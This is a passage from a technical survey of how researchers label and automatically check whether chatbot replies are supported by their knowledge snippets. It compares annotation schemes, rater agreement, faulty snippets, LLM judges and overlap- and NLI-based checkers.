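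Raters don't see the source at first because people tend to be forgiving when a conversation partner is unclear, and a source makes it easy to fill in what the reply left out. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding it was crucial for keeping raters strict. Dziri and colleagues dropped this first stage for BEGIN because over 90 percent of the conversational replies in the AIS study had passed it. That is reasonable for fluent models, but only 43 to 47 percent of replies from T5 models with no training on the task passed.

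AIS defines support by what a "generic hearer" would accept, and Ding and colleagues object that real raters know different things. In one of their examples, a document says the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan knows these mean the same thing, but someone else might call the summary unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues had already conceded that raters' cultural background and expertise would affect their judgements.

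### Which labels to offer

BEGIN (Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded INteraction) has three labels. Raters saw the snippet, the previous turn and the reply, and picked the option that fitted best.

| Label | What the instructions say it covers | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Not attributable | Anything the document can't fully verify, including false information and "personal stories/opinions" | 70.1% |
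| Fully attributable | Only information that the document fully supports | 23.5% |
| Generic | Replies too bland or unspecific to share new information | 6.4% |

Three raters labelled each of the 12,288 replies. Dziri and colleagues used the majority label and excluded replies on which all three raters disagreed. Agreement between raters was good for this kind of task, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7.

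In a pilot study, BEGIN tried to divide the unattributable replies into contradictions, relevant but unsupported statements, and off-topic replies, but dropped these categories because the boundaries were too hard to define and annotate. In one of BEGIN's examples, the snippet says that there are over 750 episodes of Pokémon, and that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated Thomas the Tank Engine. The model replied that Ringo Starr created Pokémon, that George Carlin directed it and that there were 100 episodes. The number of episodes contradicts the snippet, but the claim that Starr created Pokémon is only unsupported, so the reply belongs in two categories.

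Merging the categories made the task manageable, but BEGIN gives a wrong release date the same label as a true fact from outside the snippet. A company might want to fix every contradiction in its chatbot's replies but tolerate true additions, and it couldn't use BEGIN to find out which checker would help. The labels also don't show how many of the roughly 8,600 unattributable replies were just opinions. Labelling individual sentences or claims makes it easier to keep the categories apart, since a shorter text is less likely to contain two kinds of error.

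Ding and colleagues offer finer labels in VeriGray, a set of 2,044 sentences from summaries. They separate Contradicting sentences from Fabricated ones and add the label Out-Dependent for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. Annotators who choose it must cite a reliable web page. About 9 percent of the sentences were Out-Dependent, and raters without such a label could easily disagree about how to classify them.

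The new Out-Dependent label covers two different kinds of information. One is background knowledge that helps a reader understand the document, such as what a green jacket means in golf. The other is any true fact that the document doesn't mention. For example, "Michael Jordan plays himself in Space Jam" would count as Out-Dependent even though it doesn't draw on the snippet.

### Whether the conversation counts as evidence

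Raters need the conversation to understand the reply, but that doesn't settle whether something said earlier can count as support for a claim that the snippet does not support.

In AIS, earlier turns of the conversation can't count as evidence for a reply. In one example, a user asks which album The Verve released besides A Northern Soul, and the system repeats a sentence from one of its earlier answers. All five raters marked the reply as not attributable. This rule is sensible for the chatbot's own statements, since otherwise a mistake in one turn would become evidence for the same mistake later.

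It is harder to decide whether users' statements should count as evidence. *PICK* (Wilie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one speaker has heard that the singer Axl Rose was known for throwing tantrums. The snippet is about his vocal range, but the model replies, "He was known for throwing tantrums". If raters count the conversation as evidence, this reply is supported, and the user may take it as confirmation of a rumour.

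But ignoring what users say also leads to mistakes. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal chatbot that drafted a notice containing an email address the user had provided. The checker flagged the address as a hallucination because it wasn't in the legal documents.

A workable rule is for raters to believe users about themselves and their own affairs, but not about the world in general. Raters would then mark the email address as supported and the tantrums as unsupported. The rule would also allow advice that combines the snippet with personal details, such as the country where a user's sister works.

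Raters also need to see enough of the conversation to apply any rule. In BEGIN they saw only the previous turn, so they had to guess what "that one" meant if it referred to something from three turns earlier.

### Opinions and personal stories

BEGIN's instructions list personal stories as unsupported, so "I loved it as a kid" gets that label. Dziri and colleagues argue for strictness in their FaithDial paper. The people who wrote the wizard's replies sometimes made up a persona, and models trained on those replies may do the same. Dziri and colleagues think that a bot should acknowledge being a bot, and admit when the snippet doesn't contain the answer. In their 2022 audit, they add that speakers who shared their feelings often ignored the snippet. They do accept opinions that the snippet supports, which appear in many of FaithDial's faithful replies, and editors could also express sympathy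 if a user mentioned something very unfortunate.

In *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) prefer to exclude opinions before checking for support. They argue that people tolerate inaccuracy in personal feelings, which make conversations more engaging. Developers also rate chatbots on measures such as whether users want to talk to them again, and a chatbot that kept strictly to its source might score poorly on that.

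Their dataset, DDFC (dialogue dataset annotated with fact-check-needed label), consists of 1,317 sentences from replies in FaithDial. Crowdworkers sorted each sentence by answering up to three questions:

1. **Does it only express agreement, disagreement or feedback?** If so, it needs no check (141 sentences).
2. **Does it provide new information?** If not, it is a suggestion or something similar and needs no check (110 sentences).
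3. **Is all of it the speaker's own opinion, experience, thoughts or feelings?** If so, it needs no check (540 sentences). If not, it does (526 sentences).

The filter therefore exempts 60 percent of the sentences. Three workers sorted each sentence into one of four categories. All three chose the same category for 60.0 percent of the sentences, two of the three agreed on 36.9 percent, and Kamei and colleagues discarded the remaining 3.1 percent. Some of these disagreements don't matter, because three of the four categories lead to the same decision.

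The first step in DialFact, a dataset for fact-checking conversations, is also to check whether a reply contains anything verifiable. *TRUE* uses only the factual replies from DialFact.

Such filters cause problems because personal remarks can contain facts. In one DDFC sentence, the speaker says that resting usually relieves their lower back pain within weeks. The sentence is exempt as a personal experience, but someone with a bad back could easily take it as medical information. In another, the speaker says that bamboo is the fastest-growing plant in the world, so they would expect there to be enough of it. The paper labels this sentence an opinion but lists it among those that need checking.

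Automating the filter adds further errors. The best model that Kamei and colleagues trained, a version of Llama 2, was correct about 88 percent of the time. About 8 percent of the sentences it classified as exempt from checking did need a check.

The arguments for leniency are stronger for opinions than for personal stories. "That sounds fun" doesn't mislead anyone, but a chatbot that says "I loved it as a kid" falsely implies that it had a childhood. DDFC puts both in the same category. Separate labels would be better because researchers could then calculate the error rate with or without each type.

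### Questions and generic replies

AIS doesn't cover questions or chit-chat, so when Rashkin and colleagues tested it on Wizard of Wikipedia, they reduced the chit-chat by using only replies to messages that contained a question mark. In BEGIN, the generic label covers vague questions such as "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?" and replies such as "I don't know about that".

Instructions that don't mention suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks can produce many false alarms. Anaokar and colleagues ran an existing checker, LettuceDetect, on conversations with their legal chatbot, and only 31 percent of its flags were correct. In one reply, it flagged an offer to provide a sample letter and a question about whether the user had any evidence. The researchers blame the low precision on this kind of content, which the checker wasn't designed to handle.

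However, raters should judge any fact a reply conveys, even if it is phrased as a question. In FaithDial, for example, the bot tells a user about surfing in a sentence that begins "did you know that". If the fact were wrong, the question would misinform the user as much as a statement would.

### Partly supported replies

Suppose the chatbot says, "Space Jam came out in 1996 and I loved it as a kid." The snippet supports the date but not the memory, so the whole reply fails under both AIS and BEGIN.

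With DDFC's filter, the verdict can depend on punctuation. The crowdworkers labelled one sentence at a time, and this sentence needs a check because it isn't entirely personal. A strict check then fails it because of the memory. But if the chatbot puts a full stop after "1996", the memory becomes a separate sentence, the filter exempts it and the reply passes. Labelling claims instead of sentences would avoid this problem.

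The strict rule also makes longer replies look worse. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being unsupported, 5 percent of one-claim replies fail, compared with about 40 percent of ten-claim replies. The strict rule is reasonable if any error could cause harm. The share of unsupported claims is more informative for comparing chatbots whose replies differ in length. Another option is a separate label for partial support, as in the 2022 audit.

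### The five replies under four schemes

The table applies these schemes to the replies from the Space Jam example. In the DDFC column, replies that the filter marks as needing a check get one of the three support labels used throughout this report.

| Reply | AIS | BEGIN | DDFC filter, then support | VeriGray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No hoops movie has ever earned more than that one" | Attributable | Fully attributable | Supported | Supported |
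| B: "Space Jam was released in 1986" | Not attributable | Not attributable | Contradicted | Contradicting |
| C: "Michael Jordan plays himself in Space Jam" | Not attributable | Not attributable | Unverifiable | Out-Dependent |
| D: "I loved it as a kid" | Not attributable | Not attributable | Exempt | No-Fact (?) |
| E: "That's interesting, tell me more" | Out of scope | Generic | Exempt | No-Fact |
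| **Error rate, all five replies** | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| **Error rate, without exempt or generic replies** | 75% | 75% | 67% | 33% |

No-Fact is VeriGray's label for sentences with no factual content. The label was designed for summaries, which rarely contain childhood memories, so applying it to D is a guess. If a rater decided that D states a fact about the speaker, the label would be Fabricated, and the two rates would be 40 and 50 percent.

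These differences are unrelated to the quality of the replies, so two research groups could report error rates of 20 and 75 percent for the same chatbot without either making a mistake.

### Getting raters to agree

The studies with good agreement trained their raters. Dziri and colleagues ran two pilot rounds of about 100 examples each for BEGIN, graded the answers by hand and explained any misconceptions. They checked the work again after every 3,000 annotations. For FaithDial, workers had to pass a 20-question test, and a linguistics student reviewed a sample of each worker's output daily.

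Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators, who had to justify every rating in writing during the pilot. The researchers used these justifications, and difficult cases the annotators collected, to improve the instructions. The average time per conversational example fell from 375 seconds in the pilot to 137 at the start of the main study, when written justifications were no longer required, and to 73 by the end.

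Short sources probably help too. In the AIS study, Krippendorff's alpha for support was 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the source is a single sentence, and 0.69 on summaries of news articles. In TRIVIA+, where the average document has 9,300 characters, individual raters were right only about 77 percent of the time even after two rounds of training. Chen and colleagues suspect the documents' length caused the errors. They collected extra votes when raters disagreed, up to six per example, and later removed several of the weakest raters.

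These studies didn't compare trained and untrained raters on the same replies, so the effect of training is hard to judge. Simple labels also make agreement easier. For example, BEGIN's raters could not disagree about whether a reply was contradicted or unsupported, because both cases had the same label.

### What agreement doesn't prove

Raters can agree and still be wrong. When two TRIVIA+ raters chose the same label, they were right 89 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have been right at least 92 percent of the time (0.77²/(0.77² + 0.23²)). The gap is small, but it suggests that some examples misled both raters in the same way.

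Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators with two experts, who were co-authors of the paper, on 50 conversational examples. Agreement on support for this kind of example, measured by alpha, was 0.76 among the annotators but only 0.54 between the annotators and the experts. The annotators were more lenient than the experts, particularly about names. They accepted a document about "mayer" as evidence for a claim about John Mayer, while the experts thought it wasn't clear enough that this was the same person. In internal audits, the annotators' project lead had found 99 percent of the sampled conversational ratings to be correct, so the lead evidently shared the annotators' standards.

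Two groups of raters can also reach different results even when each is consistent. In the AIS study, 15.6 percent of the human-written replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were attributable. In the 2022 audit, the linguists judged about 33 percent to be supported by the snippet, including uncooperative replies. Some of the difference may come from the samples, since the AIS study used only replies to messages with a question mark. But agreement was high within both groups, so high agreement within one group does not show that another group would reach a similar figure.

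Recent studies suggest that annotators still disagree. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), annotators labelled 800 answers from real conversations with language models. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.591, and a lead annotator settled the disagreements. Anyone who uses only the final labels will treat the disputed answers as just as certain as the rest.

Published agreement figures can also describe labels that experts have already reviewed. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked summary sentences that were too ambiguous to evaluate. Two experts then reviewed their answers and made the final decisions, partly to ensure high agreement. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of about 0.73 for the final dataset, which is not a good guide to how often two people working alone would agree.

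## Judging against a noisy or wrong snippet

Raters and checkers compare a reply with whatever snippet they receive, even if the snippet is wrong. A search component may return the wrong page or an out-of-date one, and a dataset may pair a reply with a sentence its writer never used. It is better to record faults in the snippet separately from the verdict on the reply, because a single verdict doesn't show whether the search failed or the chatbot made something up.

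| Fault in the snippet | Example | Effect on the verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the turn | The user asks about the Hugo Award, and the snippet is about Victor Hugo | A correct answer from the model's memory is unverifiable | Judge anyway and record a retrieval fault |
| Not the text the speaker used | The reply paraphrases a sentence about Space Jam, but the dataset attaches one about shoes | An accurate reply looks unsupported | Widen the evidence to everything the speaker could see |
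| Lacks the needed fact | The user asks who directed Space Jam, and the snippet gives only its year and earnings | Any name is unverifiable, but "I don't know" is fine | Judge anyway and record the snippet as insufficient |
| Buries the fact in long text | The release year is in the fortieth paragraph | Raters and checkers may miss it and reject a supported reply | Search the text in pieces, then judge against all of it |
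| Garbled or ambiguous | A badly scanned page gives the year as "19?6" | "1996" may or may not be supported | Judge if every sensible reading leads to the same verdict, and otherwise mark as unjudgeable |
| False or outdated | The snippet still calls Space Jam the highest-grossing basketball film | A reply that repeats the error passes, and one that corrects it fails | Judge anyway and check the truth separately |
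| Contradicts itself | One sentence gives 1996 as the release year and another gives 1998 | The snippet both supports and contradicts "1996" | Record the conflict, and accept a reply that reports both years |

It is fair to check a human-written reply against more than its snippet, because word matching (TF-IDF) may have paired it with the wrong sentence. A chatbot's reply should be checked against all the text the model received and nothing more. Otherwise the check could count a claim as grounded because it appears in some other text.

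The Hugo example comes from *GLM-Dialog* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a Chinese chatbot that searches the web. In its three-turn conversation about a science fiction novel, the user opens with a greeting, and the search returns an explanation of the word "hello". The chatbot should ignore that explanation. A rating of snippet use would penalise the chatbot for doing so, but a support check would accept a plain greeting as a reply.

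### Human-chosen and retrieved snippets

Santhanam and colleagues studied how the source of a snippet affects replies. They took 100 five-turn conversations from the Wizard of Wikipedia test sets and had GPT-2 models write the next reply. They used four sizes of model and three sources of knowledge:

- the sentence the human wizard had chosen
- the closest sentence from the dataset's 5 million Wikipedia articles, found by comparing numerical representations of the conversation and each sentence (nearest-neighbour search)
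- a passage from a collection of 21 million, found by Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), a trained search model that looked only at the last turn.

They also compared three decoding methods, or ways of choosing the words of a reply. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step. Nucleus sampling picks each word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Delayed beam search samples for the first five steps and then switches to beam search. The total was 100 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 replies.

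Three crowdworkers rated each reply. In the first stage they saw the conversation and the reply but not the knowledge snippet, and scored the reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and for verifiability, meaning how much it needed verifying. The researchers discarded replies that scored below 3 for appropriateness, which left 2,781, and then those that scored below 3 for verifiability, which left 1,869.

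In the second stage, the workers also saw the knowledge and rated the reply's accuracy against it as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers averaged the three ratings. The workers also said whether the reply made up information beyond what the conversation and the knowledge provided, and the majority answer determined whether it counted as a hallucination. The table gives the results for the largest model with nucleus sampling.

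| Source of knowledge | Replies in second stage | Average consistency | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the wizard | 61 | 0.88 | 3.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 57 | 0.75 | 28.0% |
| DPR | 52 | 0.67 | 27.0% |

The 3.2 percent is only about two replies, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. However, this combination of model and decoding method is the one most favourable to the wizard's sentences. Across all 12 combinations, the hallucination rate averages about 13 percent with the wizard's sentence, 24 percent with nearest-neighbour search and 30 percent with DPR.

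These rates also leave out some of the damage from poor retrieval. About 65 percent of the replies based on the wizard's sentence reached the second stage, compared with 51 percent for nearest-neighbour search and 40 percent for DPR. Many of the replies that did not reach it had failed to fit the conversation.

### What such low agreement allows one to conclude

Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15 for consistency and 0.21 for hallucination. If 20 percent of all the answers about hallucination were "yes", two raters would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and an alpha of 0.21 corresponds to agreement only about 75 percent of the time. The label on any single reply is therefore unreliable, which makes these labels a poor test of a checker.

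The comparison between sources is more trustworthy than the individual labels, because random mistakes usually shrink a difference between groups. For example, if raters miss 30 percent of hallucinations and wrongly flag 10 percent of other replies, true rates of 5 and 40 percent will appear as 13 and 34 percent.

But raters' mistakes may not be random. A rater who sees a snippet on a different subject may assume, without reading closely, that the reply is made up, which would exaggerate the gap. The results are good evidence that retrieved snippets led to more unsupported replies, but not that the true rates were 3 and 28 percent. They also don't show which decoding method is best, since most of the differences between methods amount to a few replies.

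Santhanam and colleagues then had three internal annotators rate new replies from the smallest model, all based on the wizard's sentence. Of 1,000 replies, 584 reached the second stage, and alpha rose to 0.80 for consistency and 0.86 for hallucination. The study changed both the raters and the snippets at once, so while better raters probably helped, better snippets may have helped too.

The number of errors in this second set is unclear. According to the paper's text, 82 of the 584 replies were inconsistent (14 percent), but the percentages in its results table fit 129 (22 percent).

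The researchers used these replies to test a checker they had trained on altered Wizard conversations. They treated the wizards' original replies as consistent and made inconsistent examples by adding negations, changing names and dates, and swapping in snippets or replies from other conversations. The checker detected only 4.6 percent of the inconsistent replies. One likely reason is that many of the training examples labeled consistent were not. The 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues found hallucinations in 62 percent of the wizards' replies.

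### Letting raters answer "unclear"

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, gave raters more information. The raters, researchers from the same lab, judged 100 replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations for each model. They saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply and the knowledge that reply was based on. For models with a search component, they also saw the retrieved document that shared the most words with the model's reply. They could answer "unclear" if they couldn't tell whether a reply was knowledgeable or a hallucination.

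Raters can choose "unclear" instead of guessing when neither text settles the matter. This could easily happen here because some models received 25 documents, and the one with the most shared words wasn't necessarily the one that supported the reply. If many answers are "unclear", the remaining replies may not be typical, so researchers should report how many were unclear.

Shuster and colleagues defined hallucination as factual error, so their rates aren't comparable with those of Santhanam and colleagues. A model without retrieval hallucinated in 68.2 percent of replies. The best model with retrieval did so in 7.9 percent when given five documents and 19.8 percent when given 25. Giving a chatbot more documents can therefore make it less accurate.

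### Whether the snippet is sufficient

Raters can also judge a snippet before they see the reply. For question answering, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Support, unlike sufficiency, depends on which particular answer is being checked against the text.

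This definition of sufficient context is strict about ambiguity. If the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context places Ali in Paris, the context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context would be sufficient if it also included that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information also makes a context insufficient. A context that gives a false answer can still be sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true.

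Models can apply this definition fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched the human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. But the definition only makes sense when the user wants information. "I rewatched Space Jam last night" isn't a question, so the snippet can't contain an answer to it.

Chatbots often answer when the context is insufficient. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no context, but only 18.6 percent of questions when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent without context and 52 percent with some. When the context was insufficient, models answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time, partly from memory and partly by guessing. A support check should label most of those correct answers unverifiable.

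*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score. A sufficiency label, which records whether the snippet contains the answer, lets an evaluator accept "I don't know" when it doesn't and count it as a failure when it does.

### Checkers that fill in missing facts

Checkers may also supply missing facts from memory. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *InteGround* with claims that need several pieces of evidence. They gave checkers all the evidence, all of it plus distractors, only part of it, or part of it plus distractors. Checkers had to decide whether the evidence entailed the claim, so guessing would be right half the time.

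The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for GPT-4o and for a model trained on NLI. The claims in EntailmentBank are about elementary science, while those in HotpotQA come from questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Evidence supplied | Correct verdict | GPT-4o, EntailmentBank | NLI model, EntailmentBank | GPT-4o, HotpotQA | NLI model, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Entailed | 97.4 | 87.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
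| Complete, plus distractors | Entailed | 97.1 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 79.2 |
| Partial | Not entailed | 34.4 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 90.2 |
| Distractors, with facts missing | Not entailed | 54.4 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 94.8 |

Distractors made little difference when the evidence was complete. But GPT-4o accepted about two-thirds of the science claims when part of the evidence was missing. The researchers conclude that language models fill gaps with their own knowledge.

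Some of those errors are debatable because the missing evidence can be so obvious that a human rater might not ask for it either, such as the fact that a hemisphere of Earth is a place. For HotpotQA, where the missing facts are less obvious, GPT-4o still wrongly accepted about a quarter of the claims.

A checker can wrongly treat a claim as contradicted when the evidence doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a judge to check encyclopedia articles written by a language model, has a rule against this. The judge may label a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it, and must otherwise label it "supported" or "insufficient". According to the paper, a judge without this rule makes that mistake and overstates the rate of false claims.

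Researchers can test whether a checker depends on its evidence by removing that evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives each claim two sets of passages of equal size, one with the annotated evidence and distractors and the other with only distractors. The distractors come from other claims with similar wording, so a checker can't easily spot them by topic. A checker that still reaches a verdict without the evidence may be using its memory, although a distractor is occasionally relevant to the claim. The same test would work for dialogue if researchers replaced each snippet with a similar one that lacks the needed fact.

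Recording snippet faults also shows developers what to fix. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces 62 errors on claims whose complete evidence was available to the system. In 56 of them, the system still had all the evidence after selecting passages but reached the wrong verdict. It dropped part of the evidence during selection in only two, and the other four were operational failures. Better search would have helped this system little, but it might help much more on the open web, where the evidence may not be in the collection.

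### Irrelevant, long and garbled text

Irrelevant snippets are a particular problem for NLI models. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that a widely used one, bart-large-mnli, gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated texts. A checker that used this score would flag a reply as contradicting its snippet when the snippet was about something else.

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, trace this to the people who label the training data, who usually assume that both texts describe the same situation. In one well-known dataset, all five annotators said that a race car starting up in front of a crowd contradicts a man driving down a lonely road. The two texts contradict each other only if they are about the same road at the same time, and retrieved text may describe a different situation.

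To measure the problem, the researchers collected 1,143 pairs of a claim and a sentence from a Wikipedia page that was probably about something else. They kept only pairs that an NLI model had labelled as entailment or contradiction. Human annotators labelled 905 of the pairs neutral and only 66 contradictory. Another model, which the researchers trained on five NLI datasets, was wrong about roughly 84 percent of the pairs it labelled contradictory. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model, the figure was 63 percent. These rates would be lower on ordinary snippets, because the first model had already mislabelled most of the selected pairs.

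The annotators also marked 135 pairs as ambiguous. One pairs the claim that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001 with the sentence "In 2009 he made his directorial debut", which contradicts the claim only if "he" is Khan. For a snippet like this, raters should check the page title or the surrounding text to find out who "he" is, and use an "ambiguous" label if they still can't tell.

Checkers may miss the relevant fact in a very long snippet. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues found that every detector whose results they broke down by document length did worse above 5,000 characters. Truncating the text is risky because the missing part may contain the evidence (*Fast and Faithful*, 2026). *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a safer method, which checks each claim against overlapping pieces of the text and then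 against the whole text, using the first result as a guide. The second check matters if the evidence is spread over several pieces or if a later passage corrects an earlier one.

If the chatbot received only part of a text, the checker should check the reply against that part. Santhanam and colleagues trained their models on only the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of each piece of knowledge, so a fact further down couldn't have been the source of a reply.

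Raters can sometimes reach a verdict even when the snippet is garbled. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025), a test based on financial documents, includes files with errors like those scanning software makes. Models are still expected to answer from these files, but to decline if the document is missing or irrelevant. Raters can likewise ignore damage that doesn't affect the claim, such as a garbled actor's name when the reply is about the release year.

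### False and outdated snippets

The check measures support, not truth, so a reply that repeats an error in the snippet passes and one that corrects it fails. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) justifies this definition on the grounds that a system built to retrieve passages is supposed to answer from them. A chatbot that corrected its snippets from memory would sometimes be right, but it could also replace accurate information in a snippet with outdated information.

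A snippet entails the replies it supports, so a supported reply can be false only if the snippet is false or the reply takes something false from the conversation. For supported replies, developers can therefore check the snippets instead, which saves work if many replies draw on the same snippet. Unverifiable replies need their own truth check, and so do contradicted ones if the snippet may be wrong.

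When a snippet is false, a judge can misgrade a reply by relying on memory instead of the snippet. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had models grade answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The models were supposed to follow the new reference. Half the answers matched it, so guessing would be right half the time.

The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was another answer of the same type, picked at random from the dataset.

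| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Judges did worst on answers that matched the wrong reference, often rejecting them. Their accuracy hardly fell when the new reference matched the judge's own answer from memory, so the cause was probably the conflict with memory and not confusion about the task. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of judges and found that common prompting methods didn't solve it. But GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset in their main results, so the problem seems to depend heavily on the model.

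*Task Matters* (2025) warns that the bias could get worse as models improve. Its evidence is that GPT-5.2 did much worse on a task requiring its own knowledge when the supplied text conflicted with that knowledge. Judging a reply against a text is a different task, so the results for GPT-5 as a judge are more relevant here.

A newer study, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller bias. It used nine open models to turn true, fictional and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. On a five-point faithfulness scale, the judge Kimi K3 rated sentences based on false facts only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the difference was 0.18 points for the same sentences.

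Even the small difference may come partly from the judge, Kimi K3, which scored 0.35 points higher than human raters on true inputs but only 0.16 points higher on false ones. Some models did correct false inputs, however. Llama 4 Scout was told that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013 and wrote the real year, 1620, which made its sentence true but unfaithful to the input.

Developers can test for this bias by changing a fact in the snippet without changing the reply. If the snippet's release year changes from 1996 to 1986, the verdict on "Space Jam came out in 1996" should change from supported to contradicted. If the judge still marks the reply as supported, it is checking the reply against memory instead of the snippet.

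A separate truth check is most useful when snippets come from the open web or an old copy of a source, or when people will act on the answers. In tests by Shuster and colleagues, one model's reply named Thierry Henry as the current manager of the football club Monaco. That was true when they collected their copy of Wikipedia, but he had since left. Storing the date of each snippet would help raters spot such cases. A truth check matters less if users only want to know what a document contains, as with a contract, though someone still needs to check that it is the current version.

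*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness. A GPT-5.4 judge gave a similar average for groundedness (1.67) but a higher one for correctness (1.44). Its correctness ratings for individual answers agreed only slightly with the human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.14), so developers can't assume that a judge that is adequate for rating groundedness will also be adequate for rating correctness.

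### Snippets that contradict themselves

If two passages disagree, a reply can match one and contradict the other. A checker that looks only for supporting text will pass the reply without flagging the conflict. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) has a judge give separate scores for how far the evidence supports a draft answer, how strong the worst contradiction is, and how much of the needed information is missing. However, its conflict score combines contradictions between passages with contradictions between a passage and the answer. A groundedness check should separate these, since only the second kind can be the chatbot's mistake.

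Raters also need to check that the conflict is real. Two passages may give different release years because one gives the American release and the other the British. A reply that names the country can then be fully supported. If the conflict is real, a reply that picks one year without mentioning the other shouldn't count as supported, because the snippet as a whole doesn't establish that year.

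## Checks based on word overlap, inference and questions

The simplest automatic checkers count the words a reply shares with its knowledge snippet. Others use small language models to compare the two texts or answer questions about them. All of these methods cost far less to run than a large general model, and researchers had tried them on chatbots by 2021.

### Word overlap

The usual measure is F1 over single words, which Kang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, use under the name Knowledge F1. If the reply has r words, the snippet has s words and they share m, then precision is m/r, recall is m/s, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

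F1 = 2m / (r + s)

The Space Jam snippet has 11 words if "highest-grossing" counts as two. Reply B, "Space Jam was released in 1986", has six words and shares four of them with the snippet ("space", "jam", "released" and "in"), so its F1 is 8/17, or 0.47. Reply A, "No hoops movie has ever earned more than that one", shares no words with the snippet and scores 0. Reply B, which the snippet contradicts, therefore ranks above reply A, which the snippet supports, and any cut-off that rejects B also rejects A.

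Correcting the year in reply B would raise its score only to 0.59, because the year counts the same as any other word. A reply that copied the whole snippet and inserted "not" would score 0.96. Reply C, the true but unverifiable remark about Michael Jordan, scores 0.33, mostly because it names the film. Replies D and E, the childhood memory and the small talk, score 0, as does A.

Overlap is more useful for checking whether a model drew on the text it received. Kang and colleagues replaced part of each supplied fact with a random name, so that a chatbot couldn't produce the fact from memory, and then measured overlap with the altered fact. The score rose from 24.1 to 27.6 out of 100 as they added training meant to tie replies to the facts. These scores are hard to interpret alone, because even human-written replies scored only 28.6 on a slightly different version of the measure.

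Embedding measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the two texts, in which words with similar meanings have similar values. "Movie" then counts as a close match for "film", so reply A would no longer score 0. But "1986" and "1996" also occur in similar contexts, so the error in reply B may barely lower its score.

### Entailment from the snippet

An NLI model takes the snippet as premise and the reply as hypothesis, and returns a probability for each of the three labels. The order matters because a checker with the two texts swapped would pass any reply that repeated the snippet and added an invented claim. For example, the reply "Space Jam, released in 1996, is the highest-grossing basketball film and stars Michael Jordan" entails the snippet but isn't entailed by it.

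Only one of the three labels, entailment, should count as support. Reply C is neutral, and so are most invented facts, because a snippet rarely rules out what it doesn't mention. If neutral replies pass, the checker catches only contradictions. Santhanam and colleagues therefore grouped "not enough info", their name for neutral, with "refutes".

This rule also flags a lot of harmless talk. On the 584 replies that Santhanam and colleagues' internal annotators labelled, a model trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, caught 93 percent of the inconsistent replies, but only 32 percent of the replies it flagged were inconsistent. One reply it wrongly flagged begins "Oh thats interesting! I love Pecan pie" and then lists the accompaniments in the snippet: whipped cream, vanilla ice cream and hard sauce. The snippet can't establish that the speaker loves pecan pie, so the model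 labels the whole reply neutral.

Splitting the reply into sentences helps to isolate such remarks. A checker can also split a long snippet into chunks, and then combine the results as follows:

score(reply) = min over sentences sⱼ of [ max over chunks kᵢ of P(kᵢ entails sⱼ) ]

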